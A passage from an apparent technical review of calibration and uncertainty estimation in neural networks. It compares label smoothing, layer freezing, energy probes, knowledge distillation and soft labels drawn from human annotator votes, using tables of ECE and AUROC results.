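Wang and Zhang also report log loss after temperature scaling, which is Berta and colleagues' estimate of refinement error. It distinguishes stronger weight decay from label smoothing, which look alike in the table. On CIFAR-100, stronger weight decay worsened the ECE but reduced the log loss from 0.99 to 0.92 in one architecture and from 0.96 to 0.87 in the other, because accuracy rose by 3.5 points in both. The resulting probabilities were more useful overall despite being less well calibrated. Label smoothing raised accuracy in all eight pairings of architecture and dataset, but its log loss after scaling was higher than that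 of ordinary training in all eight. This is stronger evidence of damage than the ECE, although a more flexible adjustment than temperature scaling might recover part of the difference.

These classifiers are limited as uncertainty probes because each one predicts the class of the image, not whether the network's own answer is right, and makes its own mistakes. A low ECE at a middle layer means that the confidence of a new classifier built there can match its accuracy on average. It doesn't show that the middle layer is the best place to detect the finished network's errors. If the classifiers were trained on the same images as the network, they would also have been fitted to unusually tight clusters in the last layers, which could have made them overconfident.

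### Compression and early freezing

Wang and Zhang attribute the rise in the last layers to over-compression, meaning these layers discard too much information about the input. To estimate how much remains, they calculated how many bits it would take to record a layer's activations to a given precision, and separately trained a small decoder to reconstruct the image from those activations. If R is the reconstruction loss and H is the entropy of the images, the mutual information between image and activations is approximately H − R or more, so a higher reconstruction loss suggests that less information is left.

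Reconstruction loss increased with depth and jumped in the last few layers, where the ECE also rose. Stronger weight decay made both jumps larger. Weight decay changes many things in a network at once, so this clear correlation doesn't establish that compression caused the poor calibration. A decoder with only two convolutional layers may also fail to reconstruct an image from information that is present but hard to extract.

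If the last layers compress too much because they train for too long, stopping their training early should help. Wang and Zhang froze the upper layers of a network partway through training and let the lower ones continue. In ResNet-18, freezing the 16th layer and everything above it before the 30th epoch gave good accuracy and a low ECE. Earlier freezing generally improved calibratability but reduced accuracy, and the best combination of layer and epoch was hard to find.

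Their remedy, progressively layer-peeled training, avoids that choice. It divides the network into groups of layers and freezes them one after another from the top down. With 11 groups and 350 epochs, the top group trains for about 32 epochs and the bottom group for all 350. In ResNet-18 this largely removed the U shape and made the last layers contribute more to accuracy. The gain between the 15th and 17th layers rose from 0.14 to 2.36 points.

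Progressive freezing had the best average rank of the ten methods in the study. On CIFAR-100, Wang and Zhang combined it with the stronger weight decay, so the fairest comparison is with networks that had the same weight decay but no freezing. Freezing lowered their ECE from 4.3% to 1.0%, but it reduced accuracy by 1.8 points in one architecture and 3.9 in the other. In the second architecture, log loss after scaling was also slightly worse (0.89 with freezing, 0.87 without). Freezing therefore made confidence scores much easier to calibrate but did not clearly improve the probabilities overall.

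Compression also doesn't explain the effect of every soft target. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured cosine distances between penultimate-layer features in networks that identify people's faces. The average distance between images of the same person was 0.10 after ordinary training, 0.06 with label smoothing and 0.20 with mixup. Label smoothing therefore tightened the clusters while mixup loosened them, yet both usually make image classifiers harder to calibrate. Compression can also be useful, so the kind of information a network discards may matter more than the amount. In *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, Apostolopoulou et al. (2024) built a network that summarises its training data in a small codebook of representative points and uses an input's distance from them as its uncertainty. It predicted mistakes better than earlier methods, including ensembles that need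 more compute.

### Energy probes and the size of the logits

Two studies of predictive coding networks show a further difficulty in comparing the outputs of two networks. These networks have an extra set of weights that predicts each layer's hidden state from the layer above. Their energy is the sum of the squared errors in these predictions, plus the cross-entropy at the output. To measure confidence, a researcher fixes the output at each possible class in turn, lets the hidden states settle, and records the energy. The class with the lowest energy is the prediction, and the gap between the lowest and second-lowest energies is the confidence. Unlike the other probes described so far, this one isn't fitted to labels.

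In *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax in Discriminative Predictive Coding*, Cacioli (2026) found that the energy did not contain more information than the softmax, even though the energy depends on every layer. In each of six experiments on CIFAR-10, the energy probe was worse than the softmax at separating right answers from wrong ones. After 25 epochs of standard training, its AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.871 for the softmax.

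The likely reason is that the hidden states hardly move while settling, which lowered the energy by only 0.08%. The energy for class k is then roughly −log pₖ plus a remainder rₖ from the layer-to-layer predictions, and the gap between the best two classes is

log(p₁/p₂) + (r₂ − r₁)

The first term is already available from the output. The second mostly adds noise, because nothing in training relates it to correctness. The derivation is approximate, and the experiments used one small network design, one random seed and 1,280 test images.

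The follow-up, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026), used ten seeds and replaced cross-entropy with squared error in two of its three conditions. The last row of the table is for a bidirectional network, which also learns to predict each layer from the layer below.

| Training loss | Length of logit vector | AUROC of softmax | AUROC of energy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.5 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
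| Squared error | 0.78 | 0.836 | 0.799 |
| Squared error, bidirectional | 0.78 | 0.824 | 0.832 |

Cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times as large as the other losses did. When Cacioli divided them by about 15 to match, the AUROC of the softmax fell from 0.841 to 0.789, and its lead over the energy probe fell from 0.080 to 0.027. Cacioli therefore attributes about 66% of the lead to inflated logit scale and the remaining 34% to a better ranking that persists at any scale.

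The 66% figure depends heavily on the scale chosen for the comparison. Dividing the logits by 2 lowered the AUROC only to 0.830. Small logits alone don't produce a poor ranking, since the squared-error network had equally small ones and reached 0.836. The gap between probe and softmax was narrower in that network mainly because its probe was better by 0.039, while its softmax was only 0.006 worse. All three conditions used hard targets, so the study did not directly test the effect of softening them.

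The scale of the logits alone can change how a network appears to rank its answers by confidence. Suppose a ten-class network classifies two photographs. In the first, the top logit is 2 above one rival and 20 above the rest, which gives a confidence of 0.88. In the second, the top logit is 4.5 above all nine rivals, which gives 0.91. If every logit is halved, the confidences become 0.73 and 0.51, and the order reverses. Label smoothing shrinks logits in much this way. A hard-target network and a smoothed one could therefore have different AUROCs even if their hidden states differed only in length, and someone who compared the raw outputs would mistake a difference in scale for a difference in information.

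Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, recommend comparing models only at the temperature that gives each one the best log-likelihood on held-out data. In their ensemble experiments, the ranking of methods could change with temperature. When they have no validation set, they split the test set in half, choose the temperature on one half and measure on the other, and average over five random splits. The equivalent step for probes on hidden states is to standardise the activations before fitting.

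### Probes on matched networks

Literature searches found no study that fits the same probe for correctness or uncertainty to matched image models trained on hard and soft targets. The closest work is Wang and Zhang's appendix, which fits probes to every layer to predict the class.

Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, compares the same probe on hard-target and smoothed networks, but the probe identifies a distracting digit, not the network's uncertainty. Kudo pasted a random handwritten digit over each CIFAR-10 photograph and trained networks to classify the object in the photograph. The probe was a new classifier that predicted the digit from the penultimate activations. It was much less accurate on the smoothed networks, although they classified the objects about as accurately as the hard-target networks.

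Smoothing thus removed information from the hidden states as well as the outputs. But the digit was irrelevant to the task by design, and evidence of a likely mistake is not irrelevant in the same way. Any digit that hides a cat's face makes an error more likely, so a network could lose the digit's identity and still encode that the cat was hard to see. The theory behind the paper also covers only the output, and Kudo points out that a network could in principle compress its output while keeping redundant information in its inner layers.

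A matched study of correctness would have to address another problem that Ashukha and colleagues identify. Two networks make different mistakes, and one network's may be easier to detect, so the AUROCs of probes for each network's errors aren't directly comparable. Comparing each probe with the temperature-scaled output of its own network avoids part of the problem, because both scores then concern the same mistakes. To compare networks, Ashukha and colleagues prefer to reject the same number of answers from each and compare the accuracy of the rest.

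## Distillation: learning from a teacher's probabilities

In distillation, a second network, the teacher, supplies the targets. Unlike smoothed targets, these vary with the example, so the student can learn something about which examples are hard. The benefit depends on how good the teacher's probabilities are and how closely the student, which is often much smaller, can match them.

### Temperature and second choices

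Suppose a teacher trained on hard targets processes two photographs of cats, one sharp and one blurred. The table shows its logits for cat, dog and lorry, and the probabilities that result from dividing those logits by a temperature T.

| Photograph | Logits | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10, 6, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00004 | 0.69, 0.25, 0.06 | 0.41, 0.34, 0.25 |
| Blurred | 8, 7, 0 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.0002 | 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 | 0.38, 0.36, 0.26 |

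At T = 1, the sharp photograph has an almost hard target. At T = 4, dog has a quarter of the probability and lorry has little, so the student gets a clear signal that this cat looks more like a dog than a lorry. At T = 20, all three answers have similar probabilities, and the two photographs have almost the same target.

Write p for the teacher's probabilities at temperature T, q for the student's at the same temperature, and y for the hard target. The usual loss is

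L = (1 − w)·CE(y, student at T = 1) + w·T²·Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy and w sets the teacher's share. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Its gradient for the student's logit k is (qₖ − pₖ)/T. At high temperatures the difference qₖ − pₖ also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, and the factor T² compensates for both effects.

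When both networks use the same temperature, the divergence is zero if the student's logits equal the teacher's, apart from a constant added to all of them. A higher temperature makes unlikely answers count for more during training, but a student that matched the teacher perfectly would still have the teacher's logits. In normal use, at T = 1, that student would give the sharp cat a confidence of 0.98, as the teacher does.

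If engineers instead soften only the teacher's outputs, the student's ideal logits are the teacher's divided by T, which builds temperature scaling into the student. With T = 4, the student would give the sharp cat 0.69 in normal use. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* compared the two procedures on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-34 as both teacher and student. With a shared temperature, the students' ECE was almost identical to the teacher's. Softening only the teacher generally lowered ECE, although too high a temperature left some students underconfident.

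Distillation, like mixup, requires the last hidden state to encode more information than label smoothing does. A student can reproduce the teacher's logits only if that state encodes how strongly each example resembles each wrong class. This is a reason to expect a probe to find the teacher's uncertainty in the student's hidden states. However, the student also makes its own mistakes, which the teacher's uncertainty may not predict.

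### Softness that follows the example

To describe how much a teacher's targets vary, *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* introduces a measure called confidence diversity. It takes the probability c that the teacher gives to the correct label of each training example and computes the entropy of those values over the training set:

h = −∫ f(c) log f(c) dc

where f is the density of c. The measure is high if the values are widely spread and low if they are close together. One teacher might give every correct label 0.8, while another gives half of them 0.99 and the other half 0.61. Their average confidence is the same, but only the second distinguishes between examples. A network that fitted label-smoothed targets perfectly would be like the first teacher, with no diversity at all.

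The paper trained ten generations of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, each on the outputs of the one before and without hard labels. Test accuracy, the average uncertainty of the teachers' outputs and the diversity of those outputs all generally rose from one generation to the next. To separate the effects of uncertainty and diversity, it then trained students of a single teacher at different temperatures. Average uncertainty kept rising with temperature, but diversity levelled off at about T = 2.5, close to the point where student accuracy stopped improving. The best of these students was more accurate than any of the ten generations in the first experiment.

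That is still only a correlation, so a further experiment tested more directly whether it matters which examples get the softer targets. It drew targets of varying softness and assigned them either at random or according to how confident the network had recently been on each example. Random assignment generally gave worse accuracy and calibration. Varying the softness is therefore not enough; it has to track each example's difficulty. Distillation from a trained teacher did better still, perhaps because such a teacher ranks the examples more reliably.

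Example-specific targets don't guarantee good calibratability, though, as Wang and Zhang's results for self-distillation on CIFAR-100 showed. One possible reason is that teachers produce targets for images they were trained on. If a teacher has memorised most of these images, its confidence on them may be a poor indicator of how hard similar new images are.

### Inherited confidence

Students often inherit their teacher's level of confidence. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) used 17 teachers to train two kinds of student on CIFAR-100. They measured each teacher's calibration with a variant of the expected calibration error (ECE) that covers the probabilities of all the classes and puts the same number of examples in each bin. This error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variance in the two students' accuracy, compared with 68%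 and 56% for the teachers' own accuracy.

They then changed the teachers' calibration directly by dividing the teachers' logits by 1.5, in addition to the usual temperature of 4 for both teacher and student. The table gives the ECE of two teachers and their students, summing the overconfident and underconfident parts.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's logits | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE | Student's accuracy |
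|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | unchanged | 11.2% | 11.1% | 75.3% |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | divided by 1.5 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | unchanged | 9.3% | 16.9% | 72.7% |
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | divided by 1.5 | 2.9% | 8.7% | 73.7% |

WRN-16-2 ended up with nearly the same calibration error as its teacher in both cases, as the algebra predicts. Its accuracy was within half a point of its teacher's. ShuffleNetV1 was much worse calibrated than its teacher, ResNet32x4, probably because it was almost seven points less accurate. If it copied its teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy, it would be overconfident by about seven points more than its teacher. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) also illustrates a small student that does not inherit a large teacher's calibration.

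The accuracy gains are usually small. Across eleven pairings on CIFAR-100, rescaling the teacher changed the accuracy of students trained by ordinary distillation by −0.2 to +2.2 points. It is also doubtful that calibration itself caused the gains, because students still benefited when a higher temperature made the teacher underconfident. In the ShuffleNetV1 pairing, the student improved even though the teacher's error on the all-class measure rose from 0.081 to 0.131. Softer targets may help even when they are less accurate as probabilities.

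In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) found the same inheritance in a more unusual setting. They trained a small MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 using only the outputs of a frozen teacher. In some runs, both networks received mixup's blended images, which the teacher had never seen in training. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

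| Teacher | Teacher | Student, ordinary images | Student, blended images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | +3.5 | +1.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | +6.0 | +4.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.6 |

Without distillation, the MobileNetV2 was overconfident by 14.2 points. The overconfident teacher ResNet152V2 produced overconfident students, and the underconfident ConvNeXt-Tiny produced underconfident ones. ConvNeXt-Large's students were far less accurate than their teacher but only slightly overconfident, so their confidence must have been lower too. Blended images raised student accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points and brought students' confidence closer to their accuracy for three of the four teachers.

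Raising the shared temperature from 2 to 10 made the students trained on blends less confident. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.0% to 3.7% for the student of ResNet152V2 but raised it from 3.6% to 6.7% for the student of ConvNeXt-Tiny. The temperature would not have affected a student that matched its teacher exactly, so these changes came from the students' imperfect match to their teachers.

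Medina and colleagues also argue that the students learned something their teachers lacked. They compared each network's output for a blend with the weighted average of its outputs for the two original photographs. The students came closer to that average than their teachers did at every mixing proportion. The researchers credit mixup training, but the loss in these experiments used only the teacher's outputs, not blended labels. A simpler possibility is that a small network smooths over abrupt changes it cannot reproduce.

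### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Inherited confidence affects calibration, which temperature scaling can often repair. Calibration is separate from whether distilled students rank their right answers above their wrong ones by confidence. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) provides the broadest evidence on this ranking, from a survey of 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. To judge a training method, they looked for pairs of models that differed only in that method.

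Distillation almost always raised the AUROC of the top softmax probability. Its median gain was the largest of any training method in the survey, which also covered adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset, and training with few or unreliable labels. Distillation also improved ECE the most. Students often did much better than teachers that were poor on both measures, and pruned networks outperformed the unpruned originals they learned from. Copying a teacher's confidence can't explain these gains, so some part of the training process itself must have helped.

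This is the opposite of what label smoothing did to ranking in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues and of Xia and colleagues. The evidence is weaker, however, because Galil and colleagues ran an observational survey. They compared finished models from public collections instead of training their own, so the models in a pair could differ in ways their published descriptions leave out. They also counted any use of distillation, including during pretraining and pruning. One of the methods, published by Touvron and colleagues in 2021, trains the student mainly on the teacher's top answer, which is a hard target. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for distillation in general than for soft targets.

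The scale of the logits may also explain some of the advantage, because temperature scaling alone consistently raised the AUROC of existing models in the same survey. Repeating the comparison with each model at its best temperature would show how much of the advantage remains.

In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the ranking by making the teacher less certain only on hard examples. Their teacher was the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify short texts. They added two terms to its usual loss: a strong focal loss, and a reward for spreading probability over more answers when the teacher is wrong or gives the correct label little probability.

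They also edited the targets. If the teacher's top answer is wrong, their method moves some of its probability to the correct answer. The amount moved is the smaller of half the wrong answer's probability and 0.7 times the gap between the two answers' probabilities. For example, if the teacher gives 0.6 to a wrong answer and 0.3 to the right one, these values are 0.30 and 0.21, so the method moves 0.21. The wrong answer then has 0.39 and the right one has 0.51. All other probabilities stay the same.

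On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories, the student's AUROC for detecting its own mistakes rose from 0.83 with ordinary distillation to 0.92 with the retrained teacher and edited targets together. The retrained teacher alone gave 0.90 and the edited targets alone 0.88. This is the most direct evidence that softening targets according to difficulty can make a student's mistakes easier to find. However, it comes from one dataset, and the students being compared make different mistakes. For example, the accuracy of the smaller of the study's two students rose from about 81% to 91%.

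Calibration got worse at the same time. The table compares the ECE of the new student with the range for three other distillation methods.

| Dataset | Classes | New method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 35.9% | 3.9% to 7.6% |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 39.4% | 2.1% to 6.6% |
| MASSIVE | 60 | 10.1% | 5.9% to 8.0% |
| TREC | 6 | 18.2% | 1.3% to 2.3% |
| AG News | 4 | 6.1% | 0.9% to 4.7% |

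The new student was underconfident, which the paper considers safer than overconfidence. The paper emphasises the ECE over wrong predictions only, which on Banking77 was 27.7% for the new student and at least 74.7% for the others. But accuracy among wrong predictions is zero by definition, so this ECE is just their average confidence, and any method that lowers confidence everywhere will improve it. The AUROC does not have this flaw. Overall, the new student's confidence scores rank its predictions better but are too low, and a temperature below 1 might correct much of the underconfidence.

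The retrained teacher also helped other distillation methods. Replacing the ordinary teacher with it raised student accuracy in 15 of 20 pairings of method and dataset, left accuracy unchanged in one and lowered it in four, although the retrained teacher was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on some datasets. Gains were small on two-class tasks, where the teacher's output is effectively a single number and there are no second choices to rank.

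### Smoothed teachers

Müller and colleagues found in 2019 that label smoothing could make a teacher more accurate but its students less accurate. Shen and colleagues challenged this in 2021. They agreed that smoothing erases differences among examples of the same class, but argued that it also moves similar classes further apart, which helps a student with the distinctions it is most likely to get wrong. In their experiments, teachers trained with label smoothing usually produced students at least as accurate as those of hard-target teachers. The exceptions were mainly datasets with very many classes or with far fewer examples of some classes than of others.

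Chandrasegaran and colleagues argued in 2022 that whether a smoothed teacher helps the student depends on the distillation temperature. At a high temperature, the student's penultimate-layer hidden states drifted from their own class towards similar classes, which cancelled the extra separation between classes that smoothing had produced. At a low temperature, the drift was weak and the smoothed teacher was useful. They therefore recommend using low temperatures with smoothed teachers.

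This reconciles most of the conflicting results, and smoothing a teacher no longer looks harmful in itself. Later experiments by Kim, Kim and colleagues fit that view. They compared label smoothing with temperature scaling to soften the teacher for a small BERT student. Smoothing gave higher accuracy on two datasets, lower accuracy on two and the same on one, and the two methods averaged 88.1% and 88.2%.

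Studies disagree similarly about teachers trained with mixup. Medina and colleagues cite earlier work by Choi and colleagues in which such teachers gave degraded targets because their outputs were too smooth. But when Kim, Park and colleagues trained nine teachers with mixup, each produced more accurate students than its ordinary version did, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Mixup also made all nine teachers more accurate, so the improvement can't be attributed to softer outputs alone. Rescaling the ordinary teachers' logits, which leaves their accuracy unchanged, gave about half the average gain.

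The dispute is only about the student's accuracy. A teacher trained with label smoothing could produce a student as accurate as one taught by a hard-target teacher, yet its probabilities could still be less informative about difficulty, because it was trained to give the same probabilities to a sharp image of a cat and a blurred one.

### Distilling from a probe

If a teacher's outputs are overconfident but its hidden states are more informative, a student might learn more from a probe of those hidden states. Brown and Russell (2026) tested this in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. One of their tasks was AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five possible answers each. For each problem, they joined the last token's hidden states from all 28 layers into one vector of about 100,000 numbers, and trained a small non-linear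 probe to predict the correct answer from it. They then trained the student, an 86-million-parameter text classifier, on both the probe's probabilities and the hard labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs | 44.7% | 74.5% |
| Probe on the teacher | 50.3% | 52% |
| Student trained on the outputs | 26.6% | 48% |
| Student trained on the probe | 29.4% | 35.5% |

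The probe's average confidence was within two points of its accuracy, while the teacher's was 30 points above its accuracy. The students inherited some of this overconfidence. Brown and Russell conclude that the probe's probabilities reflect genuine uncertainty in the hidden states.

The comparison doesn't establish that the hidden states were better calibrated than the outputs, because only the probe was fitted to correct answers from the same task. With five answers, raising the temperature can lower the average confidence of the teacher's outputs to any value above 20%, including 44.7%, without changing the hidden states. The study's calibration analysis is also based on average confidence, so it doesn't show whether the probe was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

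The labels may also explain part of the probe's higher accuracy. Fine-tuning the teacher on the training problems raised the accuracy of its own outputs to 52.3%, slightly above the probe's. The output layer can evidently express this knowledge once the model has been trained for the task. A student trained on hard labels alone reached 29.3%, almost the same as the student taught by the probe, so the gain over ordinary distillation came largely from avoiding a bad teacher.

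One variant comes closer to isolating the effect of the hidden states. It fits the probe without labels, using only the requirement that exactly one of the five answers be correct. The student trained on this probe reached 28.5%, higher than the student trained on the teacher's outputs but lower than the one trained on the supervised probe. This is some evidence that the hidden states offered a better training signal than the outputs did. Comparing this probe's confidence with the teacher's would be a fairer test of calibration, since neither was fitted to the answers.

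### Distilling an ensemble's disagreement

A teacher can also be an ensemble, in which disagreement between members indicates model uncertainty. Suppose two members both give one review a 0.5 chance of being positive, but for another review, one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is 0.5 for both reviews, even though the members are both uncertain about the first and confidently disagree about the second.

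Entropy separates the two cases. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, which is 0.69 for both reviews. The average entropy of the members' individual predictions is the data uncertainty, and the difference is the model uncertainty. The first review has data uncertainty of 0.69 and model uncertainty of zero, while the second has about 0.06 and 0.64. An ordinary student trained on the average prediction gets the same target for both reviews, so nothing in its training requires it to distinguish them.

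*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) trains the student to output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. The student produces a positive number αₖ for each answer k, and these numbers define the distribution. The predicted probability of answer k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the numbers. Values of 2 and 2 and values of 50 and 50 both predict 0.5 for each answer, but the larger sum means those probabilities are more certain. Training makes the ensemble members' individual predictions as likely as possible under this distribution, so the distribution reflects their spread as well as their average.

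The teachers and students were versions of the language model Mistral 7B, and one teacher was an ensemble of differently worded prompts. The student needed only one pass through the model. It ran 11 to 36 times faster than the ensemble and was better calibrated on three of four text classification tasks. On Yahoo questions, its ECE was 4.2%, compared with 19.4% for the ensemble and 12.3% for an ordinary student. On YouTube comments, it was less well calibrated than both.

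To see whether the student kept the ensemble's division between the two kinds of uncertainty, the researchers trained on Amazon reviews and tested on other texts:

| Test texts | Ensemble, total | Ensemble, model uncertainty | Student, total | Student, model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| YouTube comments | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.52 | 0.13 | 2.16 | 0.08 |

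Model uncertainty made up 25% to 40% of the ensemble's total uncertainty but only 4% to 15% of the student's. The student's total was much larger, and most of it was attributed to the texts themselves. Even so, the student's model uncertainty was better than the ensemble's at separating unfamiliar texts from Amazon reviews. The AUROC rose from 0.47 for the ensemble to 0.82 for the student on film reviews, from 0.89 to 0.90 on YouTube comments, and from 0.92 to 0.95 on Yahoo questions. The Yahoo comparison is complicated by the number of classes, ten for Yahoo and two for Amazon, which affects the entropies. Nemani and colleagues attribute improvements over the teacher to early stopping and the regularising effect of the Dirichlet output, since faithful copying could not produce them.

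Another of their experiments suggests that good calibration did not depend on inheriting the disagreement. They fixed α₀ at five times the number of classes, so the student's certainty about its own probabilities could not vary from text to text. With a different teacher, which samples many versions of the model's weights, fixing α₀ lowered the ECE from 1.9% to 0.3% on film reviews and from 2.1% to 1.8% on YouTube comments, but raised it on the other two tasks. They ran the fixed version only once per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

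## Training on the spread of human answers

Soft targets can come from people as well as from teacher networks, with each answer's target set to the share of people who chose it. Most of the evidence on these targets comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each of 3,113 sentence pairs on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. POPQUORN has 3,700 texts, with an average of 6.7 politeness ratings per text.

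### Votes as a target

Most datasets keep only the majority label, so a photograph that 51% of people call a cat gets the same target as one that everybody calls a cat. Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the vote shares are the correct target. A network that fits these shares predicts how likely a person is to choose each answer.

This argument assumes that the disagreement is genuine, not the result of carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined cases where people disagreed about which AI response was better, and traced most of them to vague tasks or matters of style. Methods that assume a single true answer erase such disagreement. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied one such method to chatbot conversations that people had rated safe or unsafe, and the method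 assigned a probability above 99% to one answer for 92% of the conversations.

A network can also learn from the spread of votes without soft targets. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew one vote at random for each photograph at the start of every epoch and used it as a hard target. If pₖ is the share of votes for answer k and qₖ is the network's probability, the average loss over many draws is −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, which is the soft-target loss. On CIFAR-10H, a ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 87% and an ECE of 1.9% whether it was trained this way or on the vote shares. Keeping each drawn vote for 50 epochs instead of one raised the test loss from 0.50 to 0.67, probably because the network had time to memorise individual votes.

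A target based on only a few votes is noisy. If people split 60–40 on a photograph, three of them will all agree 28% of the time, which produces a hard target. Kohli trained models on random subsets of the ChaosNLI judgements and compared the gains with those from all 100 judgements per pair. Three judgements per pair gave 81% of the gain in matching the vote shares, but only 51% of the gain in identifying which pairs people disagreed about. With 20 judgements, the figures were 94% and 89%. People can also give probabilities instead of single choices, which may reduce the number of people needed. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected probabilities from six people per image.

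### Ambiguity and the chance of being wrong

Suppose people split 62–25–13 on each of 100 sentence pairs, and a model predicts exactly those shares. Its top answer is always the majority answer, so it is right every time when scored against majority labels. Its confidence is only 62%, which gives an ECE of 38%. If it is scored against the answer of one randomly chosen person instead, it is right about 62 times and is almost perfectly calibrated. Ambiguity equals the chance of being wrong only when the model is scored against a random person's answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, criticise calibration against the majority for this reason and propose measures that compare a model with the human votes on each example.

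The same choice affects probes. If the majority label counts as correct, a correctness probe has no mistakes to find in this example, however ambiguous the sentence pairs are. Conversely, a question about the capital of Australia has only one answer, but a model may still get it wrong, and a probe that detects only ambiguous questions would miss that mistake.

Researchers have found information about both ambiguity and correctness in language models' hidden states. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports that a linear boundary separates clear medical questions from ambiguous ones. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found several directions that predict correctness, often nearly at right angles to one another and specific to a type of data or task. If a correctness probe for one task can miss the correctness signal for another, there is little reason to expect an ambiguity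 probe to find that signal. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that, in image classifiers, the Mahalanobis score can track model uncertainty while being uncorrelated with human disagreement. The score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. It may be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it could not be used to tell which photographs people find ambiguous.

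Training on human votes seems to help expose mistakes as well as ambiguity. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), networks trained on the CIFAR-10H votes were much less confident when wrong than networks trained on hard targets, but only slightly less confident when right. Label smoothing, by contrast, tends to lower confidence in right answers too. A wider gap between average confidence on right and wrong answers should make mistakes easier to find, although it doesn't determine the AUROC. Some of the benefit may come from votes correcting bad labels.

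The vocabulary in this area is inconsistent. Human disagreement is normally a sign of data (aleatoric) uncertainty, while "epistemic" usually means model uncertainty. Yet an earlier version of Singh and colleagues' paper was titled *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). The boundary between the two also depends on the available information. For example, two animals that look identical in a tiny photograph may be easy to distinguish in a larger one.

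### Frozen embeddings

Singh and colleagues compared vote shares with majority labels on all three datasets. They used 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement. They passed each text through an OpenAI embedding model and each photograph through DINOv2 Small, a pretrained image network. They kept both models frozen and trained only a small two-layer network, or head, on the resulting vectors, repeating the final training with ten random seeds.

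The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the vote shares and the entropy correlation, which measures whether the head's predictions are more spread out on items where people disagree more.

| Dataset | Divergence, hard targets | Divergence, votes | Entropy correlation, hard targets | Entropy correlation, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.130 | 0.284 |
| CIFAR-10H subset | 0.596 | 0.406 | 0.353 | 0.493 |
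| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.232 | 0.286 |

Training on votes improved both measures on every dataset. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and barely changed on the others. Divergence fell by 32% on the CIFAR-10H subset, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on POPQUORN, an average of about 20%. The paper gives the average as 32%, which is the figure for the CIFAR-10H subset alone. The entropy correlation rose by 119%, 40% and 24%, which averages to the 61% that the paper reports.

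This experiment matters for readability mainly because the embeddings were frozen. Both heads received identical vectors and were tested on new items, so any ability to predict human disagreement had to come from information already in the embeddings. Training on soft targets produced a head that extracted this information better, much as better labels produce a better probe.

The representation didn't change during the experiment, so the results can't show how soft targets affect one. The modest correlations also don't show how much information the embeddings contain, because a probe fitted directly to the amount of disagreement might recover more than either head. Since the head has a non-linear layer, it is unclear whether a linear probe could recover as much.

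### Training the whole network

Kohli trained all layers of DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs and tested it on 467 others. The results below are averages over five seeds, with ECE measured against majority labels.

| Training | Divergence from votes | Entropy correlation | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.226 | 0.487 | 3.6% |
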